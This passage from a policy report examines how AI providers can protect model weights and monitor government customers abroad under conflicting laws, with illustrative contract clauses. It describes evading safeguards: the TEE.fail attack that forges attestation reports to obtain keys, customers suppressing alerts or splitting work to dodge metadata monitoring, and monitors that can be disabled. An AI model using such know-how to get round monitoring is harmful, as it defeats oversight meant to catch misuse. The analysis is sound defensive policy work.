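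The virtual hub might also cover weights. When Anthropic places Claude in Microsoft's data centre, Anthropic is arguably Microsoft's customer and the weights are Anthropic's content. This argument would not work for a company that ran its own model in its own data centre, because it would not be a customer. A provider that wants this protection should ask Saudi Arabia to mention weights explicitly.

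Immunity has less effect on misuse monitoring. It prevents the host state's officials from entering the data centre or seizing the servers, but it does not give the provider a right to read a customer's prompts. If Estonia ran a model in its data embassy, the prompts would be Estonian state records, and the provider could examine them only as far as Estonia agreed. In an extended hub under American law, the provider could probably monitor Saudi customers much as it monitors American ones. American investigators could demand the logs, while Saudi police with evidence of a planned attack might have to ask the United States for help.

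All of this depends on the host state honouring its commitments. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation instead of ending it. The International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had broken its treaty obligations to protect the embassy, but the militants still pieced together shredded documents and published them. Iran could release the hostages, but nobody could make the documents secret again, just as nobody could make a model's weights secret again once they were published.

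### Protecting weights on machines in another country

Technical protection can make a seizure useless even when the law cannot prevent it. Emirati police might enter a data centre to obtain a working copy of a model that an American provider runs there.

If the provider encrypts the weights on its drives, neither police who unplug a drive nor a thief who steals a discarded one can read them. But the computers need the key to run the model, so the provider gains little if the key is in the same building.

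The provider can instead keep the key in Virginia. Each time a computer in Abu Dhabi starts up, it requests the key over the network, and the provider's system can send or withhold it. If the police cut the power and carry the machines away, they get only encrypted files, but if they leave the power on, they may find the decrypted weights in memory.

Confidential computing addresses that weakness by preventing even an administrator with full control of the operating system from reading the running model's data. This protects the weights well against software attacks by hackers or the data-centre operator's own staff, but less well against someone who can open the machine. Nvidia's H100, for example, encrypts data travelling to and from the rest of the computer, but the weights sit unencrypted in memory inside the chip's package. Reading them there would take specialised equipment and skill,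 which a state may have or be able to hire.

The provider also has to verify the machine before sending it the key. With remote attestation, the processor sends a signed report on its identity and software, and the system in Virginia releases the key only if the report matches an approved version. If the police had installed software that copied the weights, the report would not match and the machine would not get the key.

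An attack published in 2025 has weakened confidence in this check. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With this attack, called TEE.fail, they extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestation reports, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia chips in the same servers. The attack needs physical access and control of the machine's software. A state that has seized a data centre would have both, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against such an attacker. With a forged report, the state could get the system in Virginia to send the key to a machine under the state's control.

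A provider should therefore not release keys based only on an attestation report. It can keep a list of the processors it installed and require a person's approval for unusual requests. It can also refuse all keys to a site after an alarm. This works against machines that have been switched off and new ones that the police try to start, but it cannot remove weights from a machine that is already running.

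The provider can protect machines that are already running by making each key expire. If a server has to renew its permission every hour and erase its memory if renewal fails, the police have at most an hour to attack it after the provider learns of the seizure. They may still be able to freeze the machine or block the erasure, so the provider would also want sensors that wipe the memory when someone opens the case. Short permissions make the service more prone to outages. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the Iranian attacks. If a missile cut the cables to Virginia, an hourly rule would shut down an Emirati hospital's AI system within an hour. A weekly rule would keep the system running longer, but it would also give anyone who had seized the site up to a week to attack the hardware.

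The police may also take the machines secretly. If they bring a cooperative engineer and leave the network connected, the provider may receive no alarm. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, concluded that protection against the most determined operations by leading states would take years of further work. Current methods can defeat a quick police raid or a dishonest technician, but they are much less reliable against a government that prepares in advance, controls the building and has months to work on the machines.

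## Deployment terms for places with conflicting law

A monitoring arrangement that withstands one legal demand can fail under another. The table compares six arrangements from the cases against six kinds of demand. Each cell gives the demand's effect on the monitoring of stored records, then the content a state could read as a result.

| Arrangement | Order to the provider | Order to the customer | Order to change the product | Transfer ban | Inspection ban | Seizure of servers |
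|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held logs | Survives; logs exposed | Survives; customer's own copies exposed | Survives; new prompts exposed | Fails if the logs are abroad; nothing exposed | Only automated checks may survive; nothing newly exposed | Survives if the logs are abroad; otherwise logs exposed |
| Regional logs, local reviewers | Survives; logs exposed, often to two states | Survives; customer's own copies exposed | Survives; new prompts exposed | Survives within the region; nothing exposed | Survives if the ban covers only foreigners; nothing newly exposed | Stops; logs exposed if the keys are on site |
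| Customer-held records | Survives; little exposed | State can suppress alerts; records exposed | Survives; new prompts exposed | Survives if the analysis runs locally; nothing exposed | Survives if software may scan; nothing exposed | Stops; records exposed if the keys are on site |
| Metadata only | Survives but weak; no prompts exposed | Survives but weak; customer's own copies exposed | Survives but weak; new prompts exposed | Fails if metadata may not leave; nothing exposed | Survives but weak; nothing exposed | Survives if the metadata is abroad; no stored prompts exposed |
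| Cleared staff inside the customer | Survives; little exposed | Customer can end it; records exposed | Survives if staff can check the software; new prompts exposed | Survives, but findings may not leave; nothing exposed | Survives if the staff are exempt; nothing exposed | Stops; records exposed if the keys are on site |
| No visibility | No monitoring; little exposed | No monitoring; records exposed | No monitoring; new prompts exposed only if the provider can reach the model | No monitoring; nothing exposed | No monitoring; nothing exposed | No monitoring; records exposed if the keys are on site |

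Keeping logs in the customer's country satisfies a transfer ban, but local police can then seize them with the servers. Storing them in Virginia avoids that seizure but violates the ban. Regional logs are often open to both the host state and the United States because, as Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* points out, the CLOUD Act and Section 702 still apply to American cloud companies that sell services designed for European control. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes a safeguard called Data Guardian. Employees who live in Europe approve and watch all remote access by Microsoft engineers to European customers' data, and a tamper-evident ledger records it. An American court could still order Microsoft to retrieve the data, but headquarters would find it hard to do so without European staff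 noticing.

Customer-held records are vulnerable because a state that can secretly order the customer's staff to hand over prompts can also make them suppress alerts.

A state could order the provider to change its product so that it copies prompts as they reach the model. Such an order can expose new prompts under almost every arrangement, including metadata-only ones. The main exception is a deployment that the provider cannot alter after delivery, such as Claude Gov.

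An inspection ban affects metadata monitoring least, because a provider can count requests without reading prompts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing use by multiplying together the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds of use. By this formula, 100 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10^23 operations. If a ministry's use of a letter-drafting service rose tenfold, the provider would have good reason to ask why.

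The answer might be innocent, and a dishonest customer could avoid the question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, but notes that a customer can split its work among several providers. Dangerous misuse also may not need enough computing to stand out, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Metadata also reveals little about a deployment's purpose, as the Israeli cases showed.

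Most cells marked "survives" assume that the customer isn't trying to defeat the monitoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of overseeing models while people use them. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the deployment itself. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, but they fit the military and Israeli cases. Against such a customer, the provider depends mainly on the terms it obtains before the service starts.

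### Legal review, safety signals and weaker models

The indented clauses that follow are illustrations in plain English, not quotations from any company's contract.

A provider that reviews a country's laws before entry learns what demands it may face while it can still choose where to keep records. Companies that send personal data out of the EU often use the European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses. These clauses require both parties to assess the destination country's laws and practices, document the assessment and show it to a regulator on request. The parties may consider that the recipient has never received a government demand, but they must support this with other objective evidence, such as court decisions or reports by oversight bodies.

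Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a voluntary code for technology companies, the review also covers users' rights. Companies assess the effects on free expression and privacy before entering a risky market and again before leaving one.

> Before the service starts, the provider and the customer will list every law that could force either of them to disclose records, conceal a disclosure, change the software or surrender equipment. They will update the list every year.

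The main objection is that lawyers can read a statute but not a secret order or a classified interpretation of it. A provider should therefore plan for what the statute permits, even if officials promise to use it sparingly.

A minimum safety signal alerts the provider to a problem without revealing any content. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already sends such a signal, consisting of a category and a severity. For a government customer, the signal should also show when the monitor has stopped, because a week without alerts could mean either good behaviour or a disabled monitor.

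> The monitoring software will send the provider the category, severity, time and account number of each serious alert, but no prompts or answers. It will also report daily that it is running. If these reports stop for 48 hours, the provider may pause the service.

Special hardware might eventually make the daily report harder to fake. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that could prove a deployed model ran under particular automated oversight. The proposal concerns misbehaviour by the model. A similar receipt could prove that a filter for misuse by people ran, but not that the filter caught anything.

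A government may object that even a label reveals too much. Telling a foreign company that an account in the defence ministry triggered "cyberattack, high severity" on Tuesday night may reveal an operation. The provider could accept monthly totals instead. If comparable ministries produce about five such alerts a month and this one produces forty, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the provider can ask for an explanation. But totals arrive late and don't identify accounts, so the provider could act only against the customer as a whole.

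Where a provider can monitor less, it can offer weaker models or fewer functions. Anthropic lets customers with zero data retention keep using its older models on their existing terms. OpenAI requires extra approval to store data in the United Arab Emirates and lists only GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 for processing there. It offers GPT-6 Astra in its American region. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, which a shortage of suitable chips could also explain.

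Limiting a model's functions also limits what a state can obtain. Abdalla reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that agents connected to email or a web browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. A model that only translates the text an official pastes into it has access to much less.

> The customer may use the standard model for drafting, translation and search. It may use the advanced model, or let any model run code or operate other systems, only while the provider receives the safety signal.

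This term works better against cyberattacks and weapons research than against surveillance. A security service that wants to sort millions of intercepted messages mostly needs translation and summaries, which an older model does well. If surveillance is the main concern, the provider has to consider who the customer is as well as which model they want.

### Retention limits and keys

A retention limit protects privacy but makes detection somewhat less effective. A contract can ease the conflict with local law by separating the monitoring window from any legally required archive. If a state requires six months of logs, the customer can keep the archive while the monitoring software reads only the latest 30 days.

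> The monitoring software may read prompts and answers for 30 days. After that, the provider will keep them only for a named investigation or because a law requires it. When the law allows, the provider will tell the customer why it is keeping them and the date it expects to stop.

Patient attackers can outlast any fixed limit, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times lawsuit.

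A state that wants to read the stored records must approach whichever organisation holds the keys. A customer that holds the only key has the strongest interest in resisting a foreign demand, but it can also stop the monitor from reading the records by withdrawing the key. The customer and the provider could instead split the key into two halves, each of which reveals nothing by itself. A person could then read a record only if both organisations supplied their halves.

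> Neither party may open a stored record alone. The monitoring software may combine the two halves of the key on approved hardware to run approved checks, and both parties will receive a log of each use. If either party withdraws its half, the provider may pause the service.

A split key helps most when no single state can compel both parties. It helps much less if the provider has engineers in the customer's country who can supply the provider's half. The software also needs the whole key briefly during each check, so the arrangement depends on secure processors, which an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat. A split key also slows appeals and investigations, because neither party can read anything without the other's consent.

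### Disclosure demands and gag orders

When a foreign authority demands data covered by the Commission's clauses, the recipient must tell the European customer which authority made the demand, what data it wants, the legal basis and the response. If the recipient finds reasonable grounds to consider the demand unlawful, it must challenge the demand and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. It must limit any disclosure to the minimum amount permissible. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) incorporates these clauses where European law requires them and gives them priority over Anthropic's own terms.

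The Global Network Initiative's guidelines are stricter about paperwork: companies should ask for a written demand that includes the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. The guidelines are more flexible about litigation, since companies may choose which demands to fight, considering the cost, the chance of success and the severity of the case. The Commission's rule is better for a customer because a provider cannot drop a sound objection merely to save money.

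> The provider will ask for every demand in writing and refer the authority to the customer where the law allows. It will challenge a demand if there are reasonable grounds, and it will disclose no more than the order requires.

A promise to challenge government demands for data offers little protection where courts rarely rule against the security services. Some providers also promise compensation. Microsoft, for example, commits to compensating certain customers' users if it discloses their data to a government in violation of the GDPR. This gives the company a reason to resist such demands, but compensation can't make the data private again.

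Gag orders suspend some of these promises. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, each party promises to tell the other about a compelled disclosure "except where expressly prohibited". Under the Commission's clauses, a company that is barred from giving notice must use its best efforts to get the ban waived and keep a record of those efforts. Where local law permits, it must also regularly send the customer figures on the demands it has received and challenged.

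> If a law forbids notice, the provider will ask the authority or court to lift or shorten the ban and record its attempts. It will inform the customer as soon as the ban ends. It will not use payments, codes or other hidden signals.

The last sentence rules out an arrangement like the payments in the leaked Nimbus documents. The Commission's clauses create a subtler difficulty because they separately require a company to say promptly when it can no longer comply with them. A provider under a gag order might meet this requirement by announcing, without explanation, that it cannot comply, and the customer would easily guess the reason. A judge could treat that announcement as a breach of the order, so the provider should ask the court before making it. The customer should not take silence as evidence that nobody has obtained its data.

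### Suspension and independent monitors

A safety signal is of little use if the provider has promised never to act on it. But the provider's right to suspend service should be narrow enough that a ministry can depend on the service for ordinary work.

> The provider may suspend an account at once if it reasonably suspects serious harm. It will suspend only as much of the service as is needed to remove the danger. If the safety signal stops or the customer refuses to explain an alert, the provider may suspend the whole service after 14 days' notice, or sooner if delay would be dangerous.

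Governments fear that a supplier, or the supplier's own government, will use this right for political reasons. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to this fear in Europe by promising to fight in court any government order to stop the company's European cloud operations. He said that if Microsoft were losing, it would give European partners access to computer code stored in Switzerland. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, replied that the promise to litigate holds only as long as the American government obeys its courts.

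The Swiss arrangement would suit frontier AI poorly. Partners can use a storage service's code to keep customers' files available, but with a model's weights they could run the model without the provider's monitoring. A safer continuity plan gives the customer time to export its data and connect its software to another company's model.

If the provider is not allowed to read the records behind an alert, an independent monitor has to. The monitor could be a national audit office, a retired judge, or an accredited firm whose staff have the necessary clearances. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests accredited auditors as possible recipients of cloud companies' twice-yearly usage reports. An auditor looking for misuse would need faster access, including access to content.

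> A monitor whom both parties accept may read any alert and the records behind it, and may ask for the legal basis of the work. The monitor will report one of three findings to the provider: "permitted", "prohibited" or "access refused".

The third finding matters because a state can withdraw a clearance or withhold a file. The monitor could then tell the provider, without revealing a secret, that the check had failed. The main objection is that a monitor who lives in the country may be as vulnerable to pressure as the ministry's own staff. An audit office that has criticised the government before and kept its budget is a better choice than a new body that the ministry appoints for the contract.

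### Exit and later changes in law

When a contract ends, the customer wants its data deleted, but the provider may want to keep evidence of misuse. In its addendum, Anthropic promises to delete the data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes with the customer and data needed to "combat harmful use". The last exception has no stated time limit. Under the Commission's clauses, the recipient certifies deletion. If local law forbids deletion, the recipient must keep protecting the data and use it only to the extent and for as long as that law requires.

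> When the contract ends, the provider will close all accounts and remove its models from servers in the country. Within 30 days, each party will delete the other's data and list anything it must keep, why it must keep it, and until when.

Neither party can easily verify that the other has deleted every copy. Deletion can also destroy evidence that a victim of misuse needs, so the independent monitor should be able to preserve the records behind an unresolved alert.

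A later change in the law can undo any of these terms. The contract can freeze its limits as they stood at signing, as OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement does, or provide for renegotiation. A freeze works well if the new law merely permits something the contract prohibits, because the customer can obey both, but it fails if the new law requires what the contract prohibits. Under the Commission's clauses, which cover the second case, the recipient must report the change, and the European customer must suspend transfers if no safeguard is adequate. The customer can end the arrangement if the recipient does not restore compliance within a reasonable time, at most one month after the suspension.

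> A new law that permits more will not loosen the limits in this contract. If a new law prevents a party from keeping a term, that party will tell the other as soon as it lawfully can. The affected functions will stop until the parties agree on a replacement term, and either party may leave after 30 days.

A customer may object that a legislature could accidentally interrupt the customer's service by passing a law on another subject. Limiting the pause to the affected functions reduces that risk.

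### What a contract cannot do

A contract cannot override a statute, and Anthropic's terms for American federal buyers include a small example. Agencies are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so they may have to release information that Anthropic has marked confidential, and the company gets only prior notice and a chance to seek an exemption. Even *The GNI Principles* from the Global Network Initiative, which exist to protect users from governments, direct companies to comply with all applicable laws and to honour human rights as far as those laws allow.

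A contract cannot bind a court that is not a party to it. The parties can choose English law and arbitration in London, but a judge in the customer's country can still order local staff to produce a file. The judge may treat the contract as evidence of the parties' intent and compel disclosure anyway.

Enforcement against a government is harder still. Courts in many countries will hear a claim against a foreign state over a commercial contract, especially if the state has waived its immunity in writing. But collecting the money is difficult because creditors generally cannot seize property that a state uses for public purposes, such as an embassy or a warship. A provider should therefore prefer remedies that it can carry out itself, such as closing an account, withholding the next model or letting a key expire.

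### A ministry with three conflicting laws

Suppose a country's labour ministry wants to use an American provider's models. Six thousand officials would use them to summarise benefit claims, and the IT department would use an advanced agent to look for weaknesses in the ministry's network. The country requires official logs to stay on its territory for 180 days and bars foreigners from reading official content. Its security service can order any company or official to disclose data and keep the order secret.

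The provider's usual terms include 30-day logs in the United States, review by its own employees and notice of every demand.

| Term | Conflict with the country's law | Possible redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | None | Publish the parts that are not secret |
| Safety signal | Possible, if a label counts as an official log | Get a written ruling that labels may leave |
| Weaker models | None | Older model for claims, advanced agent only with the signal |
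| 30-day retention | Yes: too short and in the wrong country | Ministry keeps 180 days; software reads the latest 30 |
| Keys | None if the ministry holds them | Provider may pause the service if the ministry withdraws them |
| Notice of demands | Yes, when the security service requires secrecy | Notice when lawful; provider stores no content |
| Suspension | None under these three laws | Limit it to accounts or functions where possible |
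| Human review | Yes: the provider's foreign staff may not read content | Citizens working for the national audit office |
| Exit and deletion | Yes, until the 180 days end | Provider deletes its data; ministry keeps the archive |
| Later changes in law | None | Stop only the affected functions |

Most of the conflicts concern where the records are kept and who reads them, and the provider can change both without giving up control of the service. The secrecy law is harder to deal with. Even if the customer holds the records, the security service can get the prompts from the ministry. This adds only modest exposure for the benefit claims, which the ministry already holds. The added exposure may be considerable for the officials' questions, because an official who asks whether a minister's instruction is legal creates a record that did not exist before.

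The sale should depend on the safety signal. If the government rules that labels may leave the country, the provider can reasonably offer both services. If it allows only monthly totals, the provider could still offer the older model for benefit claims, where the worst likely misuse is limited, but it should withhold the network agent. An agent that finds weaknesses in the ministry's network could also find them in a newspaper's, and with only monthly totals, the provider would learn of it weeks later without knowing which account was responsible.

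The provider should also ask whether the security service can use the ministry's accounts. If it can, the provider is in effect selling to the security service, and the audit office may have no authority to review what that service does.

Redesign is enough if someone outside the ministry can learn of serious misuse and the provider can act on it. Neither condition requires the provider to read official content. If either condition is not met for a powerful function, the provider should decline that function. It should decline the whole contract if the ministry insists on a ban on suspension, if the security service can secretly alter the safety signal, or if the state demands its own copy of the weights. The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* instead leaves decisions on entry and exit to each company, on the ground that services differ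 in the risks they pose. That is a good reason to judge the claims service and the network agent separately, but a company that has set no limits in advance will find it easy to justify each sale.

### Whether refusal leads to an unmonitored model

The usual objection to refusal is that the ministry will download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can monitor it. Ansari cites two researchers whose work supports part of this objection. Alexander argues that capable open-weight models make controls at a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes argues that restricting access to such models without governing the hardware moves the risk elsewhere.

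We can use invented numbers to see when the objection succeeds. Suppose officials would attempt 100 harmful projects, all of which would succeed using the provider's model without monitoring. An open-weight model is good enough for 70 of them, and the ministry would be 90% likely to switch to one if the provider refused. Refusal then leads to an average of 63 successful projects (0.9 × 70).

| Provider's choice | Successful harmful projects |
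|---|---|
| Sell, with monitoring that stops 60% | 40 |
| Refuse | 63 |
| Sell, with monitoring that stops 5% | 95 |

With these numbers, selling does less harm than refusing only if monitoring stops more than 37% of the projects. The objection is therefore a good argument for accepting a customer that agrees to effective monitoring, but a poor one for accepting a customer that rejects the safety signal and forbids suspension, because that customer would get a better model than the open one with almost no more oversight.

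The result changes as open models improve. If the open model could do all 100 projects and the ministry were certain to switch, refusal would prevent none of them, and even weak monitoring would be an improvement. But once one ministry has a frontier model without a safety signal, other customers will ask for the same terms, including some that would have accepted monitoring.

Switching does not always remove every check. A ministry without enough chips of its own would have to rent them, and the cloud company could still see how much computing it used and close its account. Ansari similarly distinguishes the safeguards inside a model, which further training can remove, from controls on the platform that runs it, which can persist. The cloud company's controls would be weak, and a ministry with its own data centre would escape them.

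An open-weight model may be the better choice for an honest labour ministry. The ministry could run it on its own servers, keep the logs for 180 days and let only citizens read them, with no conflict of laws. It would lose some quality and would have to detect the use of stolen passwords and misconduct by dishonest employees itself. The provider can help with this by helping the ministry set up its own monitoring, which costs little and doesn't require access to any claims.
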